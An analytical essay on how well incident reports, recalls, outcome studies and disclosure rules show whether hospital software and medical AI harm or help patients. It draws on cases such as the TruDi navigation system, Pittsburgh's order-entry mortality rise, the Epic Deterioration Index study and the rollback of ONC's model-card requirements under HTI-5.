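In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of AI in medical devices, which Tuoi Tre News ran in Vietnam as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA lists 1,357 authorized devices that use AI and describes the list as incomplete. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about these devices between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

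The smaller number is more relevant but still hard to interpret. Many of the other 1,286 reports may be about non-AI parts of the devices, such as cables, sensors and screens, but some could be about AI errors that the reporter did not recognize. A surgeon who sees the wrong position on a screen cannot tell whether the algorithm, the calibration or a loose sensor caused the error.

The most serious case in the investigation is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks. In the device's roughly three years on the market before that, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven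 of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull.

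Two other patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one of the main vessels that supply the brain. Both sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the device was arguably safer before Acclarent added AI. The other alleges that the company aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology before building it into the device. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still under way when Reuters published. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

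Integra is right about what the reports can establish, but the rise is large, from fewer than 3 reports a year to about 25. If the risk in each operation stayed the same, either surgeons used the system about nine times as often or people became much more willing to report problems with it. Either is possible for a new product that is selling well. The two strokes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so the cases have more in common than the software.

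Three numbers would do much to settle the matter: how many operations used the system each year, how many of those had the AI features switched on, and how many injuries occurred with the features on and with them off. Only makers and hospitals could compile these numbers. The lawsuits may reveal more, but a court order protects the surgeon's records and the material supporting one of the claims, so Reuters could not examine either.

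Other reports in the investigation are milder. One alleges that Sonio Detect, which analyzes ultrasound images of fetuses, mislabels body parts. It mentions no harm to patients, and the owner, Samsung Medison, denied that the report indicates a safety issue. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one, and that some of the others came from data display problems. That may well be correct, and investigation also often changed the presumed cause of the Swedish incidents. But Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so nobody outside the company can check its conclusion.

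### Recalls

In a recall, a maker corrects or removes a product that is faulty or breaks the rules. For software, this often means updating the product rather than returning it. Recalls are better evidence of a fault than incident reports, because the maker or regulator has accepted that something needs fixing.

Reuters also describes an August 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale. They linked 60 FDA-authorized AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came less than a year after authorization, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules.

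Faults that emerge so early suggest that makers could have found them with more testing. Makers do not have to test most AI devices on patients before selling them in the United States, because they can instead cite an earlier product, which may have had no AI. But a company that monitors its software closely will find faults sooner and recall more often than one that waits for complaints, so recall counts have the same weakness as incident reports, though to a lesser degree. Recalls also do not show how many patients the faults harmed.

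The FDA's capacity to look into such problems has shrunk. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that examined these devices left after the government began cutting staff in early 2025, according to people who worked there. Former employees told Reuters that the workload of some reviewers had since nearly doubled.

### What a useful report contains

Most medical AI in daily use is not on the FDA's list. An ambient scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, can invent a symptom, and there is no obvious place to report the error. In August 2026 ECRI widened its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe there is a hazard,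 they notify the maker and encourage it to fix the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They may also publish an alert.

When ECRI announced the change, it published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the previous year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The respondents may not be typical of American hospitals, and people who had seen an error were probably more likely to respond. The large unsure group is more worrying, because it is these people's job to know about errors, and a reporting network can't help with errors that nobody recognizes.

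Hospitals choose whether to report to ECRI's network, so, like the FDA's database, it cannot be used to calculate how often harm occurs. Its advantage is that someone independent of the maker investigates.

The content of the reports matters as much as their number. According to TechNation, ECRI advises that a reporting form should be easy to find, have few fields, prompt staff for the key facts and leave room for a description in their own words. Staff should have to report a problem only once, and the hospital should pass the report to everyone else who needs it.

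Investigators need more detail than a busy nurse has time to write. They need the product's name, version and settings, the data that went in, what appeared on the screen, what the correct output would have been, what the clinician did next and whether the patient was harmed. The version is especially important for AI because a maker may update a model without changing anything users can see, and an investigator who tests the new version may not be able to reproduce the error. Much of this information is already in the computer, so a "report a problem" button in the record system could automatically attach the version, settings, time and a copy of the screen. The nurse would then only have to explain what was wrong and what happened to the patient. The same software could count how many times staff used the tool that month, which would supply one of the missing denominators.

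## Comparisons of patient outcomes with and without the technology

Hospitals record every death, whether or not anyone suspects the software, and they know how many patients they treated. Researchers can therefore compare death rates with and without a system, which they can't do with incident reports. These comparisons became pressing in 2005, when the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues listed 22 ways one hospital's order-entry system made medication errors more likely, but could not tell from the list whether more patients died.

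### Before-and-after studies and their weaknesses

The simplest comparison is between a hospital's death rates before and after a system goes live, but one weakness is that the patients may change. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 children in the year before go-live, 200 of them critically ill, and that 20 percent of the critically ill children and 1 percent of the others die. That year, 48 children die. The next year, 300 of the 1,000 children it treats are critically ill. If the risks stay the same, 67 die, so the death rate rises from 4.8 to 6.7 percent even though the care is just as good. Researchers try to correct for this by scoring how ill each patient was on arrival, but the scores reflect only what staff recorded.

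Hospitals also rarely change only their software. They may change staffing or pharmacy rules in the same month, and a before-and-after study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the system's. Results also depend on when outcomes are counted. Staff are slow and make unfamiliar mistakes in the first weeks, so a study that stops after a few months may mostly measure this learning period, while one that starts a year later will miss it.

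A controlled study also measures outcomes over the same months in hospitals or wards that did not get the system. This accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a bad flu season, but not for other changes that only the adopting hospital made. Choosing at random who gets the system is the best protection against both, but it is uncommon because hospitals usually decide for themselves when to install software.

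### Three children's hospitals

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a commercial order-entry system to reduce errors and deaths. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether it had done so among children transferred in from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the system went live, 2.8 percent of 1,394 children died. In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.57 percent), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order* (2011).

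The visitors from Seattle learned about the missing order sets and the ban on entering orders before a child arrived, but the hospital had other problems too. *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (Digital Health, 2005) reported that the hospital installed the system in six days and that giving a drug took longer with it. A delay of minutes can matter for a child in shock. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) adds that doctors spent time at the computer that they would have spent with patients, and that drugs moved from the bedside to the hospital pharmacy.

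The hospital's decision to move the drugs was not part of the software. In a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) objected that such changes had come in along with the order-entry system. They are right that the figures do not show the software alone to be dangerous. But the hospital made these changes together and treated children under all of them at once, so the objection does little to reassure a hospital planning the same package. The five-month follow-up was also too short to include every season, as the earlier thirteen-month period did, so a seasonal rise in severe infections could account for some of the extra deaths.

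*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) looked at every admission to a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate* (Longhurst, Parast, Sandborg and colleagues, 2010) compared deaths across Stanford's children's hospital before and after it switched to order entry all at once in November 2007.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
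|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | All children admitted to a 20-bed intensive care unit, about 1,100 a year | 97,495 discharges, obstetrics excluded |
| Deaths before | 2.8% | 4.22% | 1.008 per 100 discharges |
| Deaths after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.716 per 100 discharges |
| Follow-up after go-live | 5 months | More than a year | 18 months |
| Introduction | Six days; drugs moved to the pharmacy; no order sets for critical care | Order sets written in advance, after studying Pittsburgh | Locally modified product; staff had studied other children's hospitals |

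Seattle's fall could easily be due to chance. With so few patients, the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about two percentage points to a rise of nearly one, though a rise like Pittsburgh's is very unlikely. Stanford's raw death rate fell by 29 percent, and by 20 percent after adjustment, which Longhurst and colleagues translate into about 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The margin of error on the 20 percent ran from 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true benefit may have been tiny. The "before" period also went back to 2001, and care for sick children improved in many ways over those years. Stanford Children's Health's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* acknowledges that other initiatives may have contributed.

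Pittsburgh's result is the hardest to attribute to chance, and differences in how the hospitals introduced the software may plausibly explain the gap. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's staff relied heavily on what other children's hospitals had learned from using the same core Cerner product, and that Pittsburgh's staff traced the causes of the rise in deaths and reversed it. If deaths can rise and then fall at one hospital using the same software, the product alone does not determine the outcome. However, comparing three hospitals with different patients can't show which of the differences mattered.

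### Go-live at many hospitals

The Pittsburgh result may have been due to bad luck or carelessness there. To learn whether switching to a new electronic record usually harms patients, Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) compared 17 US hospitals that had switched on a single day with 399 others in the same regions. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, for the 90 days before and after the switch. At the 17 hospitals, the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 6.74 percent to 7.15 percent, according to Healthcare Dive. Without a comparison group, this increase of about four deaths per 1,000 patients might have been attributed to the switch. Compared with the other hospitals, however, the 17 had no significant change in deaths, readmissions, or safety events such as infections and falls.

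This is reassuring about an ordinary go-live, but it leaves several kinds of harm untested. Medicare covers few children, whose deaths first raised the concern. NEJM Journal Watch points out that the researchers excluded hospitals that had introduced their systems in stages. An average over 17 hospitals could hide a sharp rise in deaths at one of them. Many of the injuries in Spokane, where orders for appointments vanished, took months to appear and seldom killed anyone, so a count of deaths within 30 days would have missed them.

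Studies of individual switches between electronic health records have had mixed results. According to *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a 2023 systematic review, reports about children's medication safety at one large academic health system rose fivefold after go-live, then returned to normal within three months. Some of that rise may reflect staff reporting more because attention was on the new system. *Looking Behind the Curtain* covers Intermountain Healthcare, which runs 23 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, where Cerner's record replaced older systems region by region. Researchers followed 41 outcomes, 10 of them about safety, and compared each region with others that had not yet switched. The safety measures showed no common pattern across sites, although the product and the parent organization were the same.

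### The learning period in a randomized trial

*Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a stepped-wedge trial at a children's hospital in Sydney that covered the period when staff were learning to use the system. Every ward eventually got the system, but in random order, so wards still waiting served as controls for those that had already switched. The researchers reviewed 35,260 medication orders, including a sample from a year after the switch.

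| | Paper charts | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors per 100 orders | 14.5 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Errors that could have caused harm needing treatment, per 100 orders | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Same drug therapy ordered twice, per 100 orders | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Errors that staff showed signs of noticing | 9.3% | 15.4% | 17.3% |

After adjusting for ward, the child's age and time, Westbrook and colleagues found that the overall error rate in the first 70 days was about the same as on paper, but potentially harmful errors were 62 percent more frequent. A year later, total errors were 36 percent below the paper level and potentially harmful errors had returned to roughly the paper level. Duplicate orders remained more common than on paper. The one-year figures are less certain than the early ones because no ward was still using paper by then.

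The extra errors did not lead to a measurable rise in injuries. Expert panels found evidence of harm in 11 children under paper charts and 10 in the first 70 days of the new system, and the rate of errors linked to harm was about 1.5 per 1,000 orders in both periods. Either other safeguards caught the new mistakes or the trial was too small to detect the difference. Most of the 21 injured children had received a wrong dose.

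Staff struggled even though training was compulsory, because a classroom has no interruptions or waiting patients. In interviews during the first weeks, doctors and nurses described delayed medicines and confusion from using paper and computer systems side by side. By six months, the complaints had shifted to new types of mistake, such as choosing the wrong line in a drop-down menu. Studies of this hospital at ten weeks and at a year would have reached different conclusions about whether the system was safe, and this may partly explain why the Pittsburgh and Stanford results differed so much.

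### The errors that the systems add

Electronic order entry removes errors such as illegible handwriting, but it introduces others that could hardly happen on paper. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* reports both effects at two Australian hospitals. After wards got a system, 358 of their 1,029 prescribing errors (34.8 percent) came from the software or the way doctors used it, though only 11 of the 358 were serious. Clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission on these wards. Without the system-related errors, they would have fallen to 0.83.

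Other studies put the share of system-related errors as low as 1.2 percent, but the figure depends heavily on how researchers look for them. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* reports 493 such errors at two hospitals, where staff had noticed only 13 percent of them before researchers reviewed the orders. A hospital that relied on its own incident reports would have concluded that its software added very few errors.

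On balance, electronic medication systems seem to reduce prescribing errors. In *How effective are electronic medication systems in reducing medication error rates* (2021), Gates and colleagues found that nine out of ten studies reported a reduction. They could not pool the results because some studies counted errors per order and others per patient or per day. Twelve studies described errors that the system had caused, but only five counted them, so the published studies measure the errors these systems prevent much better than the errors they cause.

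Estimates of the benefit also seem to shrink as study designs get stronger. Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, pooled mostly before-and-after studies and found about half as many medication errors and preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (December 2025) includes only randomized trials and reports 15 percent fewer medication errors. The trials cover a wider range of tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a hospital that expects its errors to halve is probably too optimistic.

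### Deaths on average

*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest recent pooling of studies on deaths. It identified 54 studies published between 1998 and 2022, of which 42 could be combined. Patients treated with electronic records had odds of dying about 6 percent lower than other patients, with a margin of error from 1 to 11 percent. In a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 patients die, this would mean about three fewer deaths per 1,000. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013), which covered 708 hospitals, reported a similarly small gain. Deaths within 30 days were 0.18 percent lower after adoption, which probably means about two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

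More than half of the 54 studies found no statistically significant effect, and two found harm, the Pittsburgh study and a trial of alerts about kidney injury. Only four were ordinary randomized trials. The rest mostly compared hospitals or periods that may have differed in other ways. For example, hospitals with the money and organization to install electronic records early may well have had lower death rates anyway. *Effects of health information technology on patient outcomes* (Brenner, Kaushal and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of safety outcomes and also reported that most had mixed or non-significant findings, with especially little research on clinics and long-term care. The evidence best supports a small average benefit, though good care at the adopting hospitals might explain some or all of it.

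A technology with a small average benefit can still do serious harm in some places. Suppose ten hospitals would each have 100 deaths a year with paper records. With the new system, nine of them have 88, and the tenth, which introduced it badly, has 200. Total deaths fall from 1,000 to 992, so pooling the results would show a slight benefit. Bogale and colleagues found that results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, as they would if some hospitals introduced the technology better than others. Their statistical tests showed no sign that journals had left out unfavorable studies, but such tests cannot detect harm at hospitals that never measured their outcomes.

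### Alerts and early-warning scores

An electronic record combines so many functions that no one can tell which one saved a life. Decision support is easier to study because a hospital can switch on one alert and change nothing else. Trials of alerts measure what happens to patients, whereas many researchers test predictive tools only against past records.

Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show why weak study designs can mislead. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counts ten earlier non-randomized studies, seven of which reported that patients did better with alerts. Three randomized trials were much less favorable. In one, published in 2021, more patients died in the non-teaching hospitals when their doctors got alerts. The researchers believed this harm was real and suggested several possible causes, including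 that alerts prompted doctors to give unnecessary intravenous fluids, which could harm a patient even if the alert was correct. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a 2024 meta-analysis, found more dialysis with alerts and no clear effect on deaths.

Arabi and colleagues randomized wards in five Saudi hospitals to show or hide an alert for possible sepsis, triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or confusion. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarizes the results for 60,055 admissions between 2019 and 2021. In hospital, 3.2 percent of patients died on wards with visible alerts, compared with 3.1 percent on wards with hidden alerts. After statistical adjustment, deaths were 15 percent lower with visible alerts, or one fewer death for about every 206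 patients screened.

The adjustment was necessary because wards switched to visible alerts one after another during the pandemic. Patients with visible alerts therefore came later on average, and 11.8 percent of them had COVID-19 on arrival, compared with 5.2 percent of the other patients. But the benefit appears only in the adjusted figures, so it depends on how well the model captured those changes. With alerts, the odds of starting dialysis were 20 percent higher, and the odds of a *C. difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, were 30 percent higher. A sepsis alert that leads to more antibiotics and more fluids could plausibly do both good and harm.

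Columbia University researchers reported a much larger effect in April 2025 from a system called CONCERN, which scores patients by when and how often nurses check on them. Nurses tend to check more often when something seems wrong. In a trial of 60,893 hospital stays that randomized patients in groups by unit, the risk of dying in hospital at any given moment was 35.6 percent lower when the care team could see the score, according to Liu. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* attributes the reduction to faster intervention. The trial's design is strong, but the system's developers also tested it, and an effect this large needs to be replicated elsewhere.

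### The 2026 study of a deterioration score

In July 2026 the journal *NEJM AI* published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a machine-learning score built into the patient record system made by Epic, a large American company. RWJBarnabas Health, which runs hospitals in New Jersey, had connected the score to its rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 items such as vital signs and laboratory results. When a score passes 60, the software messages the team's phones directly (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

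Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports on 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Their death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the change, and the odds of death were 18 percent lower after adjustment for risk. Without adjustment, the odds were 24 percent lower, so differences between the patients explain part of the improvement. The adjusted result corresponds to about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients.

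The extra visits from the teams cannot easily account for all 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The share of patients who got a visit rose from 25.3 to 37.5 percent, or 122 more per 1,000, so more than one in four of the extra visits would have had to save a life, without a significant increase in transfers to intensive care. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Other improvements during the same years may also have contributed, or patients in the earlier period may have been sicker than the adjustment allowed for. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the effect of the messages, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove this.

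Another academic hospital used the same Epic score differently. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports on four of its units, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who score just above the alert threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly equally ill, but only the higher scores set off the alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. The alerted patients had fewer escalations of care, a measure that combined calls to the rapid response team, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. In New Jersey, calls to the team went up, and the hospitals counted that as a success. The same score can lead to more or fewer calls depending on how staff respond,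 so a buyer can't predict its effect on patients from its accuracy alone.

### What another hospital can learn

Because Pittsburgh published its bad result, Sittig, Ash and colleagues could turn it into advice for other hospitals within a year. AHRQ PSNet's *Lessons from "unexpected increased mortality after implementation"* (2011) lists their commentary. Some of the problems, such as the missing order sets, were specific enough to fix in advance. Nobody has tested whether each fix saves lives, but the fixes are small compared with the risk.

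Few studies give this much detail. According to Fierce Healthcare's *ONC publishes new review of health IT functionalities*, a RAND Corporation review for the US government classed 77 percent of health IT studies from 2010 to 2013 as positive or mixed-positive, but found that results depended on local circumstances that the studies often described poorly. Robert Rudin, one of the reviewers, said in the interview *Health IT* that the most important improvement would be to measure and report how hospitals had introduced their systems, and Nuckols and colleagues asked for much the same.

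The New Jersey hospitals have described more of their preparation than most. Becker's Hospital Review reports that they began a pilot at one hospital in May 2023, tried the score at three more with differently staffed response teams, adjusted it after comments from clinicians, and wrote formal guidelines with their lawyers. A hospital with no critical-care staff free to answer a message at night probably shouldn't expect the same result. Other hospitals would still have to guess which steps mattered, because all 11 hospitals used the full set of measures. Publishing each hospital's results, with its team's staffing and the date of each change, would make that guess much easier. Results from a hospital where deaths did not fall would be the most useful.

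## What makers are required to document and disclose

A hospital that can't find out how a system performed elsewhere depends on what the maker has written about it. How much the maker must write varies with the country and the law that covers the product. For example, a score that identifies ward patients who are getting worse would normally count as a medical device in Germany, so its instructions must cover its performance and remaining risks. In England the maker must also write a safety case. In the United States, from December 28, 2026, a hospital can receive the same score inside its record system without any federally required description, unless the FDA treats the score as a device.

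### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification program for health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programs for sharing health data. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), a rule released in December 2023, added requirements that users be able to see how a developer had designed, trained and evaluated a predictive tool, and whether anyone had tested it for fairness.

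Under this rule, a predictive tool is one whose model learned patterns from data, such as a sepsis model. If a programmer wrote an alert to appear whenever a doctor orders two particular drugs together, the alert is not predictive, and a shorter list of required information applied to it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), that list included the alert's developer, funding and supporting publications, and whether it used data on patients' demographics or social circumstances.

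From January 2025, makers of predictive tools had to supply 31 facts about each tool, which ONC called source attributes. The facts fall into nine groups, and most people call the whole list a model card. The entries below are for an invented score that estimates a patient's risk of dangerously high potassium in the next 24 hours.

| Group | Facts | Entry for the invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Made by the record company with its own money; gives a probability from 0 to 100 percent; the output is a prediction |
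| Purpose | 4 | For doctors and pharmacists treating adults on general wards; helps them decide whether to repeat a blood test, and does not replace their judgment |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children or dialysis patients; ignores drips that staff record on paper |
| Development | 4 | 80,000 stays at three city teaching hospitals, excluding stays under a day; uses age and sex; few patients over 85; resembles large urban hospitals |
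| Fairness | 2 | The maker compared errors by sex, race and age, and retrained the model to narrow the gaps |
| Outside testing | 4 | The maker tested the score on 12,000 past stays at one rural hospital, whose patients were older, and compared it with later blood results |
| Performance | 5 | Training hospitals: flags 80 of 100 patients who develop high potassium and 10 of 100 who don't. Rural hospital: 60 and 15. Errors similar for men and women at both. No study of effects on patients |
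| Monitoring | 4 | The maker checks accuracy and fairness yearly; no results yet from the buyer's own hospital |
| Updates | 2 | A new version each year; corrections within 90 days of finding a problem |

A pharmacist at a small rural hospital could learn from this. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients develop high potassium. At the training hospitals, the score would flag 16 of them and 98 of the other 980, so about one alert in seven would be right. At the rural hospital, it would flag 12 of them and 147 of the others, so only about one alert in thirteen would be right. The hospital might still want the score, but it would know to keep its existing checks and that staff would have to deal with 159 alerts to find 12 patients.

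The calculation is possible only because this invented maker chose to publish the figures it requires. ONC left the choice of performance measures to makers. Many prefer to publish one figure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that the score ranks a patient who will develop the problem above one who won't. It is a reasonable way to compare two models on the same patients, but a buyer can't use it to work out how many alerts will be false. Makers could also mark some facts as unavailable, including outside testing, results at the buyer's own hospital and studies of patient outcomes. A maker who had never tested a score outside the hospitals that supplied its data could comply by saying so. That disclosure is still useful, because a careful buyer would see that the score needed testing first.

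Users of the record system could see all this, but patients had no right to it. According to HIMSS, the information takes the form of a plain-language description that users reach on the screen itself, by clicking through, or by following a link. The record system's maker had to fill in the list only for tools it supplied. If a hospital built a score itself or bought one elsewhere, the record system had to provide fields for the 31 facts, but the hospital had to fill them in.

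The same rule required developers to analyze and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied, set rules for handling the data, and publish a summary of these practices. ONC did not set a minimum accuracy. The certifiers checked that the software could display the facts, so a poor tool with a truthful model card could pass.

### The rule that removes the list

In December 2025, less than a year after the list took effect, ONC proposed to abolish it. ONC released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on October 26, 2026, and it appeared in the official register two days later. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter from GAO, Congress's audit office, confirms that the rule takes effect on December 28, except for some provisions that start on January 1, 2027. American makers must therefore still give their customers the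 31 facts, but only for a few more weeks.

According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the HTI-5 rule removes the requirements to display source attributes, manage the risks of predictive tools, and continually review and update both the attributes and the risk management. Overall, the rule removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged.

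ONC argues that dropping "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" will give makers more time for what their customers need. It also expects cheaper certification to attract new makers and give hospitals more choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports three reasons specific to the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, a newsletter for investors, adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and that the burden fell on a fairly small group of developers.

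The first reason is probably true, because a doctor with a sick patient has no time to read about training data. But the reader who needs the card most is the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, and some public commenters on the proposal made this point. A committee might open a card twice in five years, once before purchase and once when something looks wrong, and usage logs would show that as almost no use.

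The complaint about a small group of developers is stronger. A company that put a risk score into a certified health record had to document it, while a company that sold a similar score separately did not. ONC controls only the certification program, so it could not have required the second company to write a model card. It could treat the two alike only by dropping the requirement for the first, which is fair to makers but leaves buyers with less information.

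The department estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year. Pennic reports that the savings continue indefinitely and that the department discounts them at 7 percent a year, which gives a present value of $108.1 million ÷ 0.07, or roughly the published $1.55 billion. The estimate covers all the changes in the rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. It also covers savings to makers, not the legal costs of hospitals that still want the facts and will now have to negotiate for them one by one.

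The proposal drew more than 6,400 public comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Nonalgorithmic writes that a large majority of them opposed removing the model cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to the nutrition label on food in a letter. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its statement on the final rule does not single out the cards. The law firm Reed Smith had noted that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The cards were less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop them, so there had been little time to demonstrate it.

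ONC did reverse its plan to remove all 13 criteria on privacy and security, such as encryption and automatic log-off, after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural hospitals were the most worried, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. This argument applies at least as well to model cards. A hospital can check for itself whether a screen locks after ten minutes, but it can't see which patients' data were used to train a model, and a 25-bed hospital has little power to make a large company disclose this.

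The appeal to the discrimination rule is also weaker than it looks. That rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals and other providers, but not the makers of their decision support tools, to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The model card was the obvious place for a hospital to look this up. From December 28, makers no longer have to supply that information, although the hospital's duty remains.

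Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 facts into purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. Large hospital systems may well do so, and some makers will probably keep publishing cards they have already written. Documentation will probably be good for buyers who know what to ask for and thin for everyone else.

When disclosure is left to chance, the public may not be told about problems, as happened in Medicare's trial of AI-assisted prior authorization. In the trial, which covers six states, software helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved, over matters such as late decisions and denials that seemed inaccurate, but made no public statement. Nonalgorithmic learned of this from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights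 group, had obtained through a lawsuit.

The records also include approval rates for Texas, where the AI approved 62 percent of requests and human review raised the total to 84 percent. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. The software may have been wrong more than half the time when it withheld approval, or its job may have been to approve the easy cases and send the rest to a person, in which case the later approvals would be expected. One of the 31 source attributes, the tool's intended role in the decision, is meant to clarify this kind of question.

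### Usability tests become a declaration

Model cards cover predictive tools, but most errors in ordinary record software come from screens, lists and forms. The "safety-enhanced design" certification criterion, which deals with these errors, has required makers to design functions such as drug ordering around their users, and then to test the finished product with at least ten users for each function. The makers reported how often users failed a task, what errors they made and how long they took, and ONC published the results in its list of certified products.

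Tests with ten users could catch the worst screens but would miss many of the errors that injure people. If one doctor in ten misreads a field such as "Total Volume" on the potassium form, the chance that at least one of ten testers will misread it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. If one in fifty misreads it, the chance is only 18 percent, although a busy hospital would see the mistake every week.

Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* noted that ONC had proposed to drop the criterion. The final rule keeps it, but Gayed reports that attestation, the maker's formal declaration that it has met the requirement, replaces laboratory testing of the finished product. The declaration has some value because a maker could get into trouble for a false one, but it doesn't help buyers compare products. Two companies can sign the same declaration even if users of one product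 make three times as many errors as users of the other.

HTI-5 also ends makers' yearly plans for testing certified software in real clinics and narrows the results they must report. The government's remaining program for publishing data on certified products first focused on how well they exchange information, and it publishes little about whether people can use them safely.

### When the FDA requires more

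The FDA can ask for much more when decision support software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information such as test results, must offer support or recommendations, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

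The fourth condition lets makers avoid regulation by being transparent. A program that recommends a lower dose can stay outside FDA regulation if it cites the kidney result and the guideline behind the advice, but it is a device if it recommends the same dose because of a pattern no one can describe. This division makes sense in principle, since doctors can catch some errors in advice they can check, but someone else has to catch the errors in advice they can't. It also gives makers a reason to explain their products.

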